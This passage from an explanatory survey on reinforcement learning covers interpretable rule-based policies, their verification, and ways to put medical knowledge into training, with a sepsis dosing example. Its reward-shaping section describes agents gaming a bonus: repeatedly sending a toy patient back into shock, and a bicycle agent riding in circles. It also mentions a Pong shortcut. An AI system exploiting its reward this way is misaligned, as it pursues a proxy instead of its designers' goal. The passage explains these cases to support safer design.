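For comparison, the early system QT-Opt learned to grasp objects from more than 580,000 real attempts, according to the review *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026). The tasks differ too much for an exact ratio. Part of the saving comes from moving work to an earlier stage, because models of this kind learn from tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations before RL begins. But many tasks can share that earlier training, and the demonstrations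 come from people who already know what to avoid. Practice on the real robot still takes enough resources that *Reinforcement Learning for Real-Time Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) treats sample efficiency as a fundamental challenge.

### Knowledge that nobody can list

Pretraining gives an agent knowledge, but that knowledge is stored in weights, so nobody can read off a list of what the agent knows about eggs or allergies. Some of that knowledge may be missing or wrong.

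*LIBERO-Plus* (2025) tested several leading vision-language-action models under altered conditions. Modest changes, such as to the camera's viewpoint or the robot's starting position, cut success from 95% to below 30%. Rewording the instructions made little difference because the models tended to ignore them altogether. Telling such a robot something in plain language may therefore not affect what it does.

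*LIBERO-PRO* (2025) found that some models reached for where an object had been during training, even when it had been moved slightly to one side. One model could carry out two instructions separately but not when they were combined. These are the same problems with handling new arrangements and reusing learned skills described earlier, but in agents trained on far broader data than DQN. Newer models may cope better, but success rates alone are not enough to show this. *Is Success All You Need?* (2026) reports that under altered conditions a robot's movements can change substantially even when it still completes the task. For example, a robot arm could pass a test by reaching a cup, but take an unexpected route that may hit a person standing nearby.

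The argument's fifth premise, that an agent learning from reward alone misses much of what people know, therefore still holds for agents that start from scratch. It needs different wording for pretrained agents, which begin with some of that knowledge, but nobody can list which parts or confirm that they are correct. A dosing agent built on a model trained on the medical literature has probably learned the 65 mmHg blood pressure target, along with older advice and the criticism of both. The model's answers about the target may differ from what determines the agent's doses.

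Engineers can still check for a particular danger, for instance by giving the agent charts of patients with a known allergy and seeing what it prescribes, but someone must first describe the danger. A description precise enough to test is often precise enough to build into the system directly, which is more reliable than hoping the model learned it from its training data.

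## Can a policy be learned as rules that people can read?

Researchers found the Pong shortcut by reading a decision tree, so an obvious alternative to opaque policies is readable ones. Researchers can train a network as usual and then copy its policy into a decision tree or a short program, or they can learn logical rules from reward. Both methods have produced short policies that do as well as networks in small games. Whether they could do the same for a task like sepsis dosing depends largely on who decides what the rules can mention.

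### Copying a network into a decision tree

A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the ball is above the paddle, and each branch ends in an action. Trees are hard to train from reward because their questions can't be adjusted in tiny steps the way a network's weights can. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) introduces VIPER, an algorithm that avoids this problem by training a tree to imitate a network that already plays well.

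The simplest kind of imitation is to record the network's games and train a tree to predict its actions. But the tree makes mistakes, which lead to situations the network never got into, and the tree has no examples to follow there. An older algorithm called DAgger lets the tree play and asks the network what it would have done in each situation the tree reaches. VIPER adds a weight for how much each situation matters:

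1. The network plays several games, and the algorithm records each state along with the network's action.
2. Each recorded state s gets the weight V(s) − min Q(s, a), where V(s) is the return from following the network and the minimum runs over all actions. This is what the worst possible action would cost.
3. The algorithm draws a training set in which states appear in proportion to their weights, and fits a tree to it with a standard method.
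4. The tree plays, the network labels the states the tree visits, and these join the earlier ones.
5. After repeating steps 2 to 4 many times, the algorithm keeps the tree that does best in validation.

Suppose the Q-values of all 25 doses range from 69 to 71 for one patient and from 20 to 75 for another. If the network picks the best dose each time, the weights are 2 and 55, so the second patient's state appears about 27 times as often in training. The tree can then use its limited number of questions on the patient for whom the dose matters.

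Bastani and colleagues use an invented corridor to show why it is not enough to count how often a learned policy's actions match those of the best policy. The best policy walks left for a long time and turns off just before the end to collect a reward. An algorithm that counts matching actions selects a policy that always goes left, which matches the best policy in every state but one but collects no reward. It rejects a policy that always goes right, which matches in almost no states but reaches another reward nearly as large.

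On Atari Pong, VIPER's tree reached the perfect score of 21 with 769 nodes, while DAgger's needed 7,967. The tree's inputs described the ball and the agent's paddle but not the opponent's, so it could not use the shortcut from the later Pong study, even if the network it copied did. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) finds that VIPER's trees still do not offer the best trade-off between size and performance. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) points out the more basic limit that the copy performs poorly whenever a tree is a bad fit for the network's policy.

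### What a computer can prove about a tree

Few people would read a tree with 769 nodes, but Bastani and colleagues wanted trees mainly because computers can check them. Every branch is a list of simple inequalities, so a program called a solver can check every possible case instead of a sample.

They tried this on a toy version of Pong in which the ball bounces off a wall instead of an opponent's paddle. VIPER produced a tree with 31 nodes that played perfectly in testing. The researchers then wrote the tree and the game's physics as a single logical formula and used a solver to search for starting positions from which the paddle misses. The solver found that when the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle swings back and forth and may miss it. They traced this to a region where the tree chose a clearly bad action, and added one question at the top of the tree to correct it.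 The solver then found no more counterexamples, which proves that the repaired tree never loses this game. Each check took less than five seconds.

The original network did not have this fault, so the copying probably introduced it. But the researchers could not tell whether the network had other faults.

The researchers had no equations for Atari Pong, so they could not prove that the decision tree wins. Instead, they measured how far the inputs could change before the tree changed its action, which took under three seconds per state. A leading tool for checking neural networks took between 12 and 649 seconds on four states and had not finished the fifth after an hour. The comparison dates from 2018, and the gap may be smaller with newer tools.

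Verification in a hospital would have the same limit as in Atari Pong. A solver could prove that a decision tree for dosing never gives two litres of fluid to a patient with recorded heart failure, because that depends only on the tree. Proving that patients survive would also require equations for how a patient responds to treatment, which nobody has.

### From trees to programs

Programs can be more compact than trees. In programmatic RL, which Verma and colleagues introduced in 2018, a person writes a *sketch* that defines what kinds of program are allowed, and a search guided by a trained network fills in the gaps. For dosing, a sketch might be "if [measurement] is below [number], give [dose], otherwise give [dose]". According to Bastani and colleagues, the early programs did worse than networks even on cart-pole, a standard task of balancing a pole on a moving cart.

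A newer method does much better on some tasks. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *From Black Box to Executable Logic*, turns a trained network into a program of logical rules, written in the language Prolog. The method first records the action the network selects in every state the game can reach. It then builds an ordered list of rules that reproduces those selections. In each state, the first rule whose conditions hold determines the action. Finally, the method tries edits to the list and keeps only those that increase the return.

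The first test was a small game with a key and a locked door. It had 16,944 reachable states, few enough to calculate every return exactly. Garrido-Merchán deliberately stopped training some of the networks early. The edited programs beat these networks in all 15 runs and were optimal in 14.

For three of the weaker programs, Garrido-Merchán also had Claude, a language model, read the rules and suggest repairs. Claude found that the rule for walking to the key did not apply next to the door, so an agent without the key got stuck there. Its edits raised the programs' returns, which had been between 0.34 and 0.50, to the optimum of 0.81. This took one or two trial evaluations per program, while the automatic search needed 57 to 98. The result is direct evidence that reading a policy can help to repair it, although it covers only three programs and the reader was not a person.

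The same paper examines how much return a copy can lose. Suppose the program and the network disagree in a share ε of the states the network visits, with later visits counting for less. If R is the largest reward in one step, the loss is at most

2Rε / (1 − γ)²

In this game R and γ are both 0.99, so with 5% disagreement the guarantee allows a loss of up to 990. That makes it useless, because the best possible return is 0.81. A finer calculation, which measures how much each disagreement changes the return, found that the program's return was 0.073 higher than the network's, but it requires an exact model of the game. For a dosing policy, someone could easily report 95% agreement with the original network without knowing whether the other 5% matters.

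Garrido-Merchán then tested whether the programs transfer to new layouts in DoorKey, the grid game from the previous section. Each program came from a network trained on an 8×8 grid and ran unchanged on grids of other sizes. The typical program had nine rules.

| Policy | 6×6 | 8×8 (training size) | 16×16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prolog rules | 0.947 | 0.950 | 0.988 |
| VIPER tree, relational inputs | 0.947 | 0.969 | 0.979 |
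| VIPER tree, row and column numbers | 0 | 0.505 | 0 |
| Original network | 0.950 | 0.966 | 0.978 |

The trees that used row and column numbers failed because a question such as "is the agent in column five or beyond?" means something different on a grid of a different size. This is good evidence for describing situations through relations, but it doesn't show that rules transfer better than networks, since the network did just as well. The rules also had a lot of help from one predicate, which contains a hand-written search for the shortest path to the key, the door or the goal.

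### Learning rules directly from reward

Hazra and De Raedt's system, DERRL, learns rules from reward without needing a trained network to copy. It uses a network to generate a rule for each action, and trains that network with reward to choose the rule's conditions. The network does not take the state as input, so the rules are fixed once training ends and people can then ignore the network.

Their worked example has two objects, a and b, and two actions, r and s. The predicate p describes one object and q relates two. With the variables X and Y, there are six conditions a rule could contain, such as p(X) or q(Y, X). The network gives each one a probability of belonging to the rule. For action r, it gives p(Y) 0.8, q(Y, X) 0.7 and the others 0.4 or less, and the resulting rule is

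r ← p(Y), q(Y, X)

or "take action r if some object Y has property p and stands in relation q to another object X". Strict logic would make the rule simply true or false, which would not tell training how to adjust the probabilities. DERRL therefore treats them as weights and computes a score. For a rule with n conditions, the score is

max(0, sum of the weights of the true conditions − n + 1)

Suppose p(a) and q(a, b) are true. With Y as a and X as b, both conditions hold and the score is max(0, 1.5 − 2 + 1) = 0.5. If only p(Y) held, the score would be max(0, 0.8 − 2 + 1) = 0, and if only q(Y, X) held, it would also be 0. So the formula works like a softened "and". DERRL tries every assignment of objects to the variables and keeps the highest score, which is 0.5 here.

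Suppose the rule for action s scores 0. A softmax function turns the two scores into probabilities, which gives r

e^0.5 / (e^0.5 + e^0) ≈ 0.62

and s the remaining 0.38. If choosing r leads to high rewards, training increases the two weights and r becomes more likely. Even with both weights at 1, its probability would be only 0.73, so the agent keeps trying other actions during training.

In the blocks world, DERRL learned two rules for moving a block:

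move(X, Y) ← top(X), on(X, Z), isFloor(Y)

move(X, Y) ← top(X), top(Y), goal_on(X, Y)

The first rule moves the top block of a stack to the floor. The second rule puts X on Y when that is the goal and nothing is on either of them. Suppose c is on b, b is on a, and the goal is to have a on b. The first rule moves c and then b to the floor. Nothing is on a or b now, so the second rule puts a on b. Different variables must stand for different objects, which prevents the first rule from moving a block that is already on the floor.

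People can add background knowledge as axioms, such as that two blocks cannot each be on top of the other. A rule that requires both can never apply, so DERRL penalises it. The penalty is the product of the probabilities of the conditions that should not appear together. If an axiom ruled out combining p(Y) with q(Y, X), the rule above would incur a penalty of 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, which training could reduce by lowering either probability. These axioms help the network avoid rules that can never apply, but they do not forbid dangerous actions, and training can override them if the reward is large enough.

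Hazra and De Raedt compared the rules with an ordinary network and with random play:

| Test | DERRL | Ordinary network | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks world, as in training | 0.97 | 0.97 | −0.18 |
| More blocks | 0.92 | −0.21 | −0.22 |
| A different goal | 0.96 | −0.18 | −0.18 |
| DoorKey, as in training | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| More keys and doors | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.05 |

The ordinary network is a weak baseline here because its inputs are fixed. But a graph network, which is designed to handle relations, also scored only −0.20 with more blocks and −0.18 with a different goal. DERRL learned about as fast as the ordinary network, so its advantage comes from reusing what it learned, not from needing fewer trials.

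### Rules that people can edit

*Interpretable and Explainable Logical Policies via Neurally Guided Symbolic Abstraction* (Delfosse, Dhami and colleagues, 2023) presents NUDGE, a system that combines the two routes. NUDGE starts with a very general rule for each action, adds one condition at a time, and keeps the candidates that best match a trained network's choices. It then learns the rules' weights from reward. With the tightest search, it needed only five to eight rules for each of three small games. Using rules from an expert, it did better than DQN on one Atari game, Asterix, and about as well on another, Freeway.

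In one of the small games, a fish eats smaller fish and avoids bigger ones. The researchers changed the game so that colour mattered instead of size, and replaced the policy's "is bigger" predicate with "same colour". The edited policy scored 3.26 without retraining. A network trained on the original game, which could not be edited in this way, scored −0.37, not much better than random play at −0.64.

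Reading the rules alone can still be misleading, because the policy's behavior depends heavily on how the rules are weighted. In Loot, a game about matching keys to chests, NUDGE scored 5.66. With the same rules but every weight set to 1, it scored 0.51, about the same as random play. Inspecting such a policy is therefore harder than following a list of if-then statements.

*Neural DNF-MT* (Baugh, Dickens and Russo, 2025) trains a network whose nodes gradually come to behave like "and" and "or", then removes most of the weights. Inputs are 1 for true and −1 for false. For example, a node with two inputs, a weight of 6 on each, and an offset of −6 acts as an "and". If both inputs are true, the total is 6 + 6 − 6 = 6, which the node's tanh function turns into almost exactly 1, or true. If one is false, the total is 6 − 6 − 6 = −6, which becomes almost exactly −1, or false. An offset of +6 would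 make the node an "or", and a weight of −6 means "not".

After training, the method removes unnecessary connections, rounds the remaining weights to −6, 0 or 6, and checks that the policy still behaves the same way. Each node is then a logical rule. A person can also edit a rule by hand and translate it back into the network, which runs faster than a logic program. Baugh and colleagues report that the method performs about as well as opaque networks.

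This two-way translation works only for policies that always take the same action in the same state. If a policy has to choose at random, only the "and" nodes become strict rules, and the program lists the action probabilities for each combination of their outputs. Ten nodes can produce up to 2¹⁰ (1,024) combinations, although many may never occur.

### Where the predicates come from

In all these systems, a person has to decide what the rules can refer to. Hazra and De Raedt supplied the predicates `top` and `goal_on`, Garrido-Merchán wrote the path search, and NUDGE's designers defined when two objects are close together. A system that lacks a necessary predicate cannot express the right rule, however long it trains.

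The agent also has to work out which predicates are true. In the Atari experiments, software read the objects from the game's memory. A robot or car would need a neural network to recognise objects, and a rule such as "brake if a pedestrian is ahead" does nothing when the network misses the pedestrian. People can read the rule but not the network it depends on. This is less of a problem in sepsis care, where most inputs are already named, numerical values, but the patient's history is harder to represent. Without Sun and Tang's second network to compress that history, someone would have to define predicates such as "blood pressure has been falling for two hours".

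The meaning of a predicate such as "left of" can depend on the game. Shindo, Rößler and colleagues (2026) point out in *GRAIL* that being left of a diver in the submarine game Seaquest depends only on horizontal position, but being left of a ladder in Kangaroo is useful only on the same platform. GRAIL learns such meanings from reward. For each predicate, a small network takes the horizontal and vertical distances between two objects and outputs a value from 0 to 1. Reward alone might lead it to swap left and right, so a language model first writes a general definition of each predicate, and training penalises departures from that definition. This penalty can fade during training.

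The researchers tested GRAIL on simplified games that had no enemies and gave rewards only for the main goals. These results use Claude as the language model.

| Source of the definitions | Kangaroo | Seaquest |
|---|---|---|
| Human expert | 3,683 | 983 |
| Language model, unchanged | 910 | 559 |
| Learned from reward only | 1,280 | 953 |
| GRAIL | 3,625 | 981 |

GRAIL nearly matched the expert's definitions in both games, but some of its concepts did not match their names. In Kangaroo, "left of ladder" was sometimes true because of a ladder on another platform, and "on ladder" favoured the top platform, probably because reaching it gives a large reward. Someone who read only the rules would not notice these problems. The researchers noticed them because a function of two distances is easy to plot as a map. A predicate with 20 inputs would be as hard to inspect as any other network. People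 still supplied the list of predicates, and a language model wrote the rules.

GRAIL builds on BlendRL, an earlier system that mixes a readable policy with an opaque one. If β is the network's share of control, the probability of each action is

β × (network's probability) + (1 − β) × (rules' probability)

Other rules can set β. In Kangaroo, these rules give control to the network when a monkey or a thrown coconut is close, and to the logical rules when nothing is around. This division makes sense for playing the game, since dodging requires quick reactions that are hard to write as rules, but it is the opposite of what safety requires. A person can read how the agent walks to a ladder and when the network takes over, but not what the network does in the dangerous moments.

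In the full games, readable rules did not guarantee that an agent would prioritize the main goal either. In Seaquest, BlendRL with expert definitions averaged 4,706 points but never rescued all the divers, which is the game's main goal. GRAIL, with definitions that started from another language model, GPT-4o, did so about once per game. In Kangaroo, GRAIL with Claude had the highest score but reached the joey 0.79 times per game, compared with 3.48 for BlendRL.

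### What readability costs

In the measurements, how well readable policies perform depends on the task and on how many rules people will tolerate, contrary to the common assumption that they must perform worse. Higher scores are better throughout.

| Task | Network | Readable copy | Size of the copy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atari Pong | 21 | 21 | 769 nodes | Bastani and colleagues |
| Half-cheetah, a simulated running robot | 4,189 | 4,014 | 9,757 nodes | Bastani and colleagues |
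| Acrobot, swinging up a jointed arm | −84.3 | −87.2 | about 12 rules | Garrido-Merchán |
| Cart-pole, short list | 490 | 210 | 9 rules | Garrido-Merchán |
| Cart-pole, long list | 490 | 480 | about 120 rules | Garrido-Merchán |
| LunarLander, landing a spacecraft | 221 | 155 | about 300 rules | Garrido-Merchán |

The nine rules for cart-pole push the cart towards the side where the pole is tipping, much like a textbook solution. They agree with the network in about 90% of states, but small errors build up over hundreds of steps, and the policy almost never reaches the score that counts as solving the task. The choice of readable form also affects the score. On cart-pole, decision trees beat the rule lists by more than 75 points on average.

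Garrido-Merchán also gives a proof that explains why rule lists can become so long. Suppose rules can only compare each of d measurements with B − 1 fixed thresholds, which divide its range into B levels. Each combination of levels is a region. If the boundary between two actions runs diagonally across the measurements, the number of regions it passes through grows like B^(d−1). With ten levels, that is on the order of 1,000 regions for four measurements and 10 million for eight.

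A well-chosen predicate can avoid this. Doctors sometimes use the shock index, which is heart rate divided by systolic blood pressure (the higher of the two pressure readings). The boundary "shock index above 1" is a diagonal line on a plot of heart rate against pressure, so approximating it takes many rules that test each measurement separately. If someone supplies the index as a predicate, one rule is enough. Much of the apparent conflict between readability and performance therefore depends on whether people know the right concepts in advance. They know them for stacking blocks and for parts of medicine, but not for the fine movements of a running robot.

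All these comparisons use small tasks, often with predicates that the designers chose to suit them. The results show that readable policies can match neural networks on such tasks, but this is weak evidence that they would do so in hospitals.

### Readable rules and the four needs

Policies learned as readable rules are most useful for inspection before deployment. The Pong tree, the toy Pong solver and Claude's repairs each exposed or fixed a fault that test scores had not explained. People can inspect a dozen rules with well-defined predicates, and a solver can check trees that nobody would read. Most of the evidence, though, concerns the size of policies rather than how well people understand them. Garrido-Merchán treats readability as a proxy for goals such as auditing and does not measure it, so the number of rules a hospital's reviewers could check is still a guess.

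Strict rules can also exclude known dangerous actions. In an ordered list, a pharmacist could put an allergy rule at the top, and it would override everything below. Weighted rules are less reliable because they express preferences, not prohibitions. In DERRL's example, action s had a 38% chance of being chosen although its conditions were not met. An agent that always took the highest-scoring action would avoid s in that example, but its rules would still not prohibit s. A shield can enforce a prohibition even if the policy isn't readable.

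For the doctor at the bedside, the rule that determined the dose is the reason for it, but that reason may not explain much. "Pressure below 65 after fluids, so start a vasopressor" identifies what triggered the dose, but not why it should help this patient. In an ordered list, the full reason also includes the fact that no earlier rule applied, which is manageable to check with nine rules but impractical with 120.

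Learned rules remain weakest where data is scarce. Relational rules cope well with more blocks or larger grids because the right action still depends on the same relations. A patient with an unusual combination of illnesses may need a different action, and neither copying a network nor learning from reward makes up for the missing data. Garrido-Merchán's rule lists end with a default, which is the network's most common action in the cases that no other rule covers. In a dosing policy built this way, a patient who fits no other rule would get the most common dose from those cases. Because the list is readable, a doctor can see the default and change it to "call a consultant".

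## How can human knowledge be put into training?

Scarce records leave out much of what doctors know, so people have to supply it some other way. In deep RL they can do this at five points. Suppose doctors want a sepsis agent to take account of the danger that large volumes of fluid pose to a patient with heart failure. They could

- add "has heart failure" to the *state description*, if the records allow it
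- subtract points from the *reward* when the agent gives such a patient a large dose
- make the agent try large doses on these patients less often during *exploration*
- scale down the *Q-values* of those doses when the agent chooses between actions
- add a term to the *loss*, the error that training reduces, which grows when the network rates a large dose above a small one for these patients.

Any of these may speed up learning. But if the policy is a neural network and the knowledge is used only in training, the finished network is no easier to interpret, and its decisions are not guaranteed to be consistent with the doctors' guidance.

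### Supplying concepts

Payani and Fekri tested the first option in a harder version of the blocks world. Their agent had to stack boxes on top of a blue one, and it saw only a 64-by-64-pixel image. A network estimated the position of each box, and hand-written definitions turned the positions into concepts such as "above" and "is covered". The agent then learned rules for moving boxes in terms of these concepts.

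With four boxes, the agent and A2C, a standard deep RL algorithm that learned from the pixels alone, each needed about 7,000 episodes. With five boxes, the agent needed about 20,000, while A2C needed more than 130,000 and still failed at times. In a second game, which required finding keys and opening locked boxes in the right order, the agent learned the simpler version in 700 episodes, but A2C had not learned it after 100 million.

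The two agents also learned in different ways, so these gaps don't measure the value of the concepts alone. In the key game, Payani and Fekri tested the effect of a single concept, "item", which they defined as any square other than the background or the agent. The agent learned four times faster when every rule for moving had to include this concept than when the concept was merely available, probably because the agent no longer tried moving to empty squares. The same restriction would make a game unsolvable if the agent sometimes had to move to an empty square.

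This agent is an exception to the general point about readability because its policy consists of rules. Each possible condition in a rule has a weight m between 0 and 1. An optional penalty proportional to m(1 − m) pushes the weights towards 0 or 1, so that a condition is either in the rule or not. The network that locates the boxes is still opaque.

### A bonus that leaves the best policy unchanged

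*Reward shaping* means adding terms to the reward to steer what the agent learns. In a toy example, a patient can be in shock, stable or discharged. Treatment takes the patient from shock to stable. The agent can then discharge the patient, which earns a reward of 10 and ends the episode, or stop treatment, which brings the shock back. With a discount factor of 0.9, treating and then discharging a patient who starts in shock is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9.

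A designer who wants the agent to learn faster might add a bonus of 3 whenever the patient becomes stable. Treating and discharging is then worth 3 + 9 = 12. But an agent that keeps stopping treatment and starting it again collects the bonus every second step, which is worth

3 + 0.81 × 3 + 0.81² × 3 + … = 3 / (1 − 0.81) ≈ 15.8

so the best policy is now to keep sending the patient back into shock. This has happened in practice. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quotes an experiment from 1998 in which researchers rewarded an agent for riding a bicycle towards a goal but did not punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles around the starting point.

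*Potential-based* shaping avoids the problem. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which estimates how promising the state is. A step from s to s′ then earns the extra reward

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Let the potential be 3 for the stable state and 0 for the other two. Becoming stable then adds 0.9 × 3 − 0 = 2.7 to the reward, and leaving the stable state adds 0.9 × 0 − 3 = −3, whether the patient is discharged or goes back into shock. Treating and then discharging the patient is worth 2.7 + 0.9 × (10 − 3) = 9, the same as before.

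| Policy, starting in shock | Original reward | Plain bonus | Potential-based bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat, then discharge | 9 | 12 | 9 |
| Treat, stop, treat again, forever | 0 | 15.8 | 0 |

The reason is that each potential the agent gains is taken away again at the next step. Over two steps, from s₀ through s₁ to s₂, the extra reward is

γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] = γ²Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₀)

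and the potential of the middle state has cancelled out. Over T steps the total is γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). If the final state has a potential of 0, only −Φ(s₀) remains. That amount is the same for every policy, so the ranking of policies can't change. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains why the final potential has to be 0: there is no next step in which to take it back.

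Ng, Harada and Russell proved this result in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999). They also proved that no other bonus that depends only on the step taken is safe in every environment.

The potential doesn't have to be sensible. If a designer mistakenly gave the stable state a potential of −3, treating and discharging would still be worth −2.7 + 0.9 × (10 + 3) = 9. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) relies on this property when it takes potentials from a model whose estimates of how close an agent is to its goal may be wrong.

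But the theorem covers only the best possible policy, not how the agent behaves during training, and training may stop well short of that policy. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, showed that potential-based shaping has the same effect on learning as starting the Q-values at Φ(s) instead of 0. The choice of potential can therefore speed up learning or slow it down, depending on how good the potential is. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, cautions that this equivalence holds for tables of Q-values and may not hold for neural networks.

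### A penalty that is meant to change it

The same theorem means potential-based shaping can't make the best policy safer. Suppose the toy patient could also receive a drug that leads straight from shock to discharge but sometimes damages the kidneys. The reward has no penalty for kidney damage, so the drug is worth 10 and the standard treatment 9. The designer's choice of potentials can't change that difference.

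A plain penalty can change which treatment the agent prefers. Subtracting 2 for each use of the drug lowers its value to 8, and the standard treatment becomes the best policy. Subtracting 0.5 is too little, because the drug's value falls only to 9.5 and the agent still prefers it. The designer has to guess how large the penalty should be, as researchers did when they retrained the AI Clinician. If it is too large, the agent may withhold the drug from a patient who has no alternative.

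Many medical rules are about actions, such as "avoid this drug", but an ordinary potential depends only on the state. One method turns any extra reward into a potential that also depends on the action and the time. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) reports that later work found this conversion can still change the best policy. That later work instead shrinks the extra reward so that it has no influence by the end of training, which protects the original goal but also removes any lasting effect of the rule.

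### Rules that guide the agent's choices

Researchers can also use rules to influence which actions the agent tries, instead of changing the reward. *Faster and Safer Training by Embedding High-Level Knowledge into Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2019) added an early system of this kind, rule-interposing learning, to DQN. When DQN picks an action that breaks a rule, the system has probability p₀γᵗ of replacing it with a random action that the rules allow. Here γ is a decay rate, not the discount factor.

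The researchers distinguished two kinds of rule. Acceleration rules, such as "move the paddle towards the ball", started with a probability of 1 and a decay rate of 0.8, so after ten rounds of decay they applied only 11% of the time. Safety rules applied throughout training without decay. With acceleration rules, DQN reached a fixed score in 8% to 32% less time on three simple games. In a grid with traps, a single safety rule kept the agent out of every trap during training.

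When rules conflict, the system ignores the whole set, which is a serious weakness. In sepsis care, one rule might require fluid when blood pressure is low and another might forbid it when the heart is failing. For a patient with both conditions, the network would decide without any rules.

Veronese and colleagues use rules in two ways and can reduce their influence when the rules are unreliable. A number ρ expresses how far the designer trusts the rules. When the agent explores, each action that follows from the rules gets the weight ρ and every other action gets 1 − ρ. The weights are then divided by their sum to give probabilities. With ρ at 0.8 and one recommended action out of five, the agent picks that action with probability

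0.8 / (0.8 + 4 × 0.2) = 0.5

instead of 0.2. This bias is weaker when there are more actions. If the rules recommended one of the 25 sepsis doses, six out of seven exploratory doses would still go against them.

When the agent is not exploring, it multiplies the Q-value of each action by 1 + εw, where w is the action's weight and ε is the current exploration rate. Suppose the network gives the recommended action 0.50 and another action 0.60. Taking the weights as 0.8 and 0.2, the adjusted values for two exploration rates are:

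| Exploration rate ε | Recommended action | Other action |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 × 1.40 = 0.70 | 0.60 × 1.10 = 0.66 |
| 0.3 | 0.50 × 1.24 = 0.62 | 0.60 × 1.06 = 0.64 |

The agent follows the rule in the first row and the network in the second. As ε falls during training, the network has more influence on the agent's choice. The formula works only if Q-values are positive. If both actions had a value of −10, the first row's factors would turn them into −14 and −11, and the agent would choose against the rule. This can't matter much in the games tested, where no reward is negative, but it could in a hospital application that used penalties in training.

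The DoorKey results above suggest that rules from an easy task can help with harder ones. In a second game, OfficeWorld, the rules came from delivering coffee to an office, and the agent had to deliver both coffee and mail. The researchers compared their method with plain DQN and with a *reward machine*, which Yu and colleagues describe as a small diagram of a task's stages that issues rewards as the agent moves through them.

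Veronese and colleagues report that their method achieved the highest average return in OfficeWorld, while the reward machine learned more slowly and less reliably. Their method also beat the reward machine in the DoorKey settings where it beat plain DQN. Rescaling the Q-values accounted for most of the improvement and was nearly as good alone as both techniques together. Biased exploration alone helped less but gave a faster start. Checking the rules added about 5% or less to training time. These results are decent evidence that rough rules can reduce the number of trials needed, though they come from two grid games with five runs per method.

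### When the knowledge is wrong or incomplete

The OfficeWorld rules were incomplete, which made one of them misleading. Under that rule, an agent that has the coffee should go to the office, even if it has not yet collected the mail. The agent still learned the task, presumably because the rules only nudged it and their influence faded.

The agent's performance depends on how much the designer trusts such rules, which is set by ρ. On the 8×8 DoorKey grid with four keys, the agent did worse when ρ was 0.5 or lower because the rules had too little influence. It also did worse when ρ was close to 1 because it relied too heavily on rules that came from a simpler task. Veronese and colleagues chose 0.8 by trial and error. This would be hard to do in a hospital, where nobody can repeat the training on real patients to find the best setting.

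Putting wrong knowledge into the loss did lasting damage in one experiment. *SymDQN* (Amador and Gierasimczuk, 2025) used a 5×5 grid in which an agent gains a point for eating a cross and loses one for eating a circle. It added networks that recognise shapes and predict the immediate reward of each move. Training also penalised the network for violating an axiom: if one move has a higher immediate reward than another, it must also have a higher Q-value.

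The axiom sounds reasonable but is false whenever a small loss leads to a larger gain. Suppose a circle blocks the way to three crosses. With a discount factor of 0.99, eating the circle and then the crosses is worth about

−1 + 0.99 + 0.98 + 0.97 = 1.94

while stepping onto an empty square earns nothing immediately and only delays the crosses. The correct Q-values favour the circle, but the axiom demands the opposite. Treatments such as chemotherapy also make a patient worse before they help.

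The researchers also tried using immediate rewards in a filter that was switched off during training. When the trained agent played, the filter removed moves whose predicted reward was well below the best one available. These are the results at the end of training:

| Agent | Share of the maximum score | Share of circles eaten |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.64 | 0.10 |
| With shape recognition and reward prediction | 0.66 | 0.08 |
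| The same, plus the axiom | 0.53 | 0.00 |
| The same, plus the filter | 0.71 | 0.00 |
| The same, plus both | 0.59 | 0.00 |

The axiom made the agent careful but worse at the game than a network with no added knowledge. The filter is just as short-sighted, but it raised the score, perhaps because it didn't change the learned Q-values. Designers can also remove a bad filter immediately, but they have to retrain the network to remove a bad axiom from the loss.

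None of these experiments tested a dangerously false rule, such as an outdated dosing guideline. In the closest tests, misleading rules did little harm when their influence faded and considerable harm when it didn't. But a rule whose influence fades can't protect anyone after training, so designers who are unsure of a rule have to choose between limiting the harm it can do and making sure the agent keeps following it.

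### Testing the knowledge on a trained policy

Another way to deal with doubtful knowledge is to try it out before relying on it. Tappler, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues (2025), in *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement*, do this with a method called LEGIBLE, which starts from a network that has already been trained:

1. Run the policy for 600 episodes and look for simple rules that describe what it does or avoids. Keep only rules that are at least 90% accurate and apply in at least 1% of cases.
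2. Extend each rule using something people know about the task, such as a symmetry. In Pac-Man, "don't go north if there is a wall to the north" also gives rules for east, south and west.
3. Run the policy again with the extended rules enforced, and test whether its score improves significantly.

An improvement means the policy had learned something in one situation but had not applied it in similar ones. In two Pac-Man levels, for example, the policies had learned not to walk into a wall to the north when there was no food there, but had not fully learned this for other directions. The method therefore finds a fault and describes it in words that people can check.

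The researchers then combined the rules that helped. They compared the result with the original policy and with a policy trained for twice as long:

| Task | Original policy | With rules | Trained twice as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man, full size | 1,591 | 2,014 | 1,552 |
| Motorway driving | 42 | 110 | 69 |
| Roundabout | 361 | 777 | 499 |
| Intersection | 11.5 | 12.7 | 11.7 |

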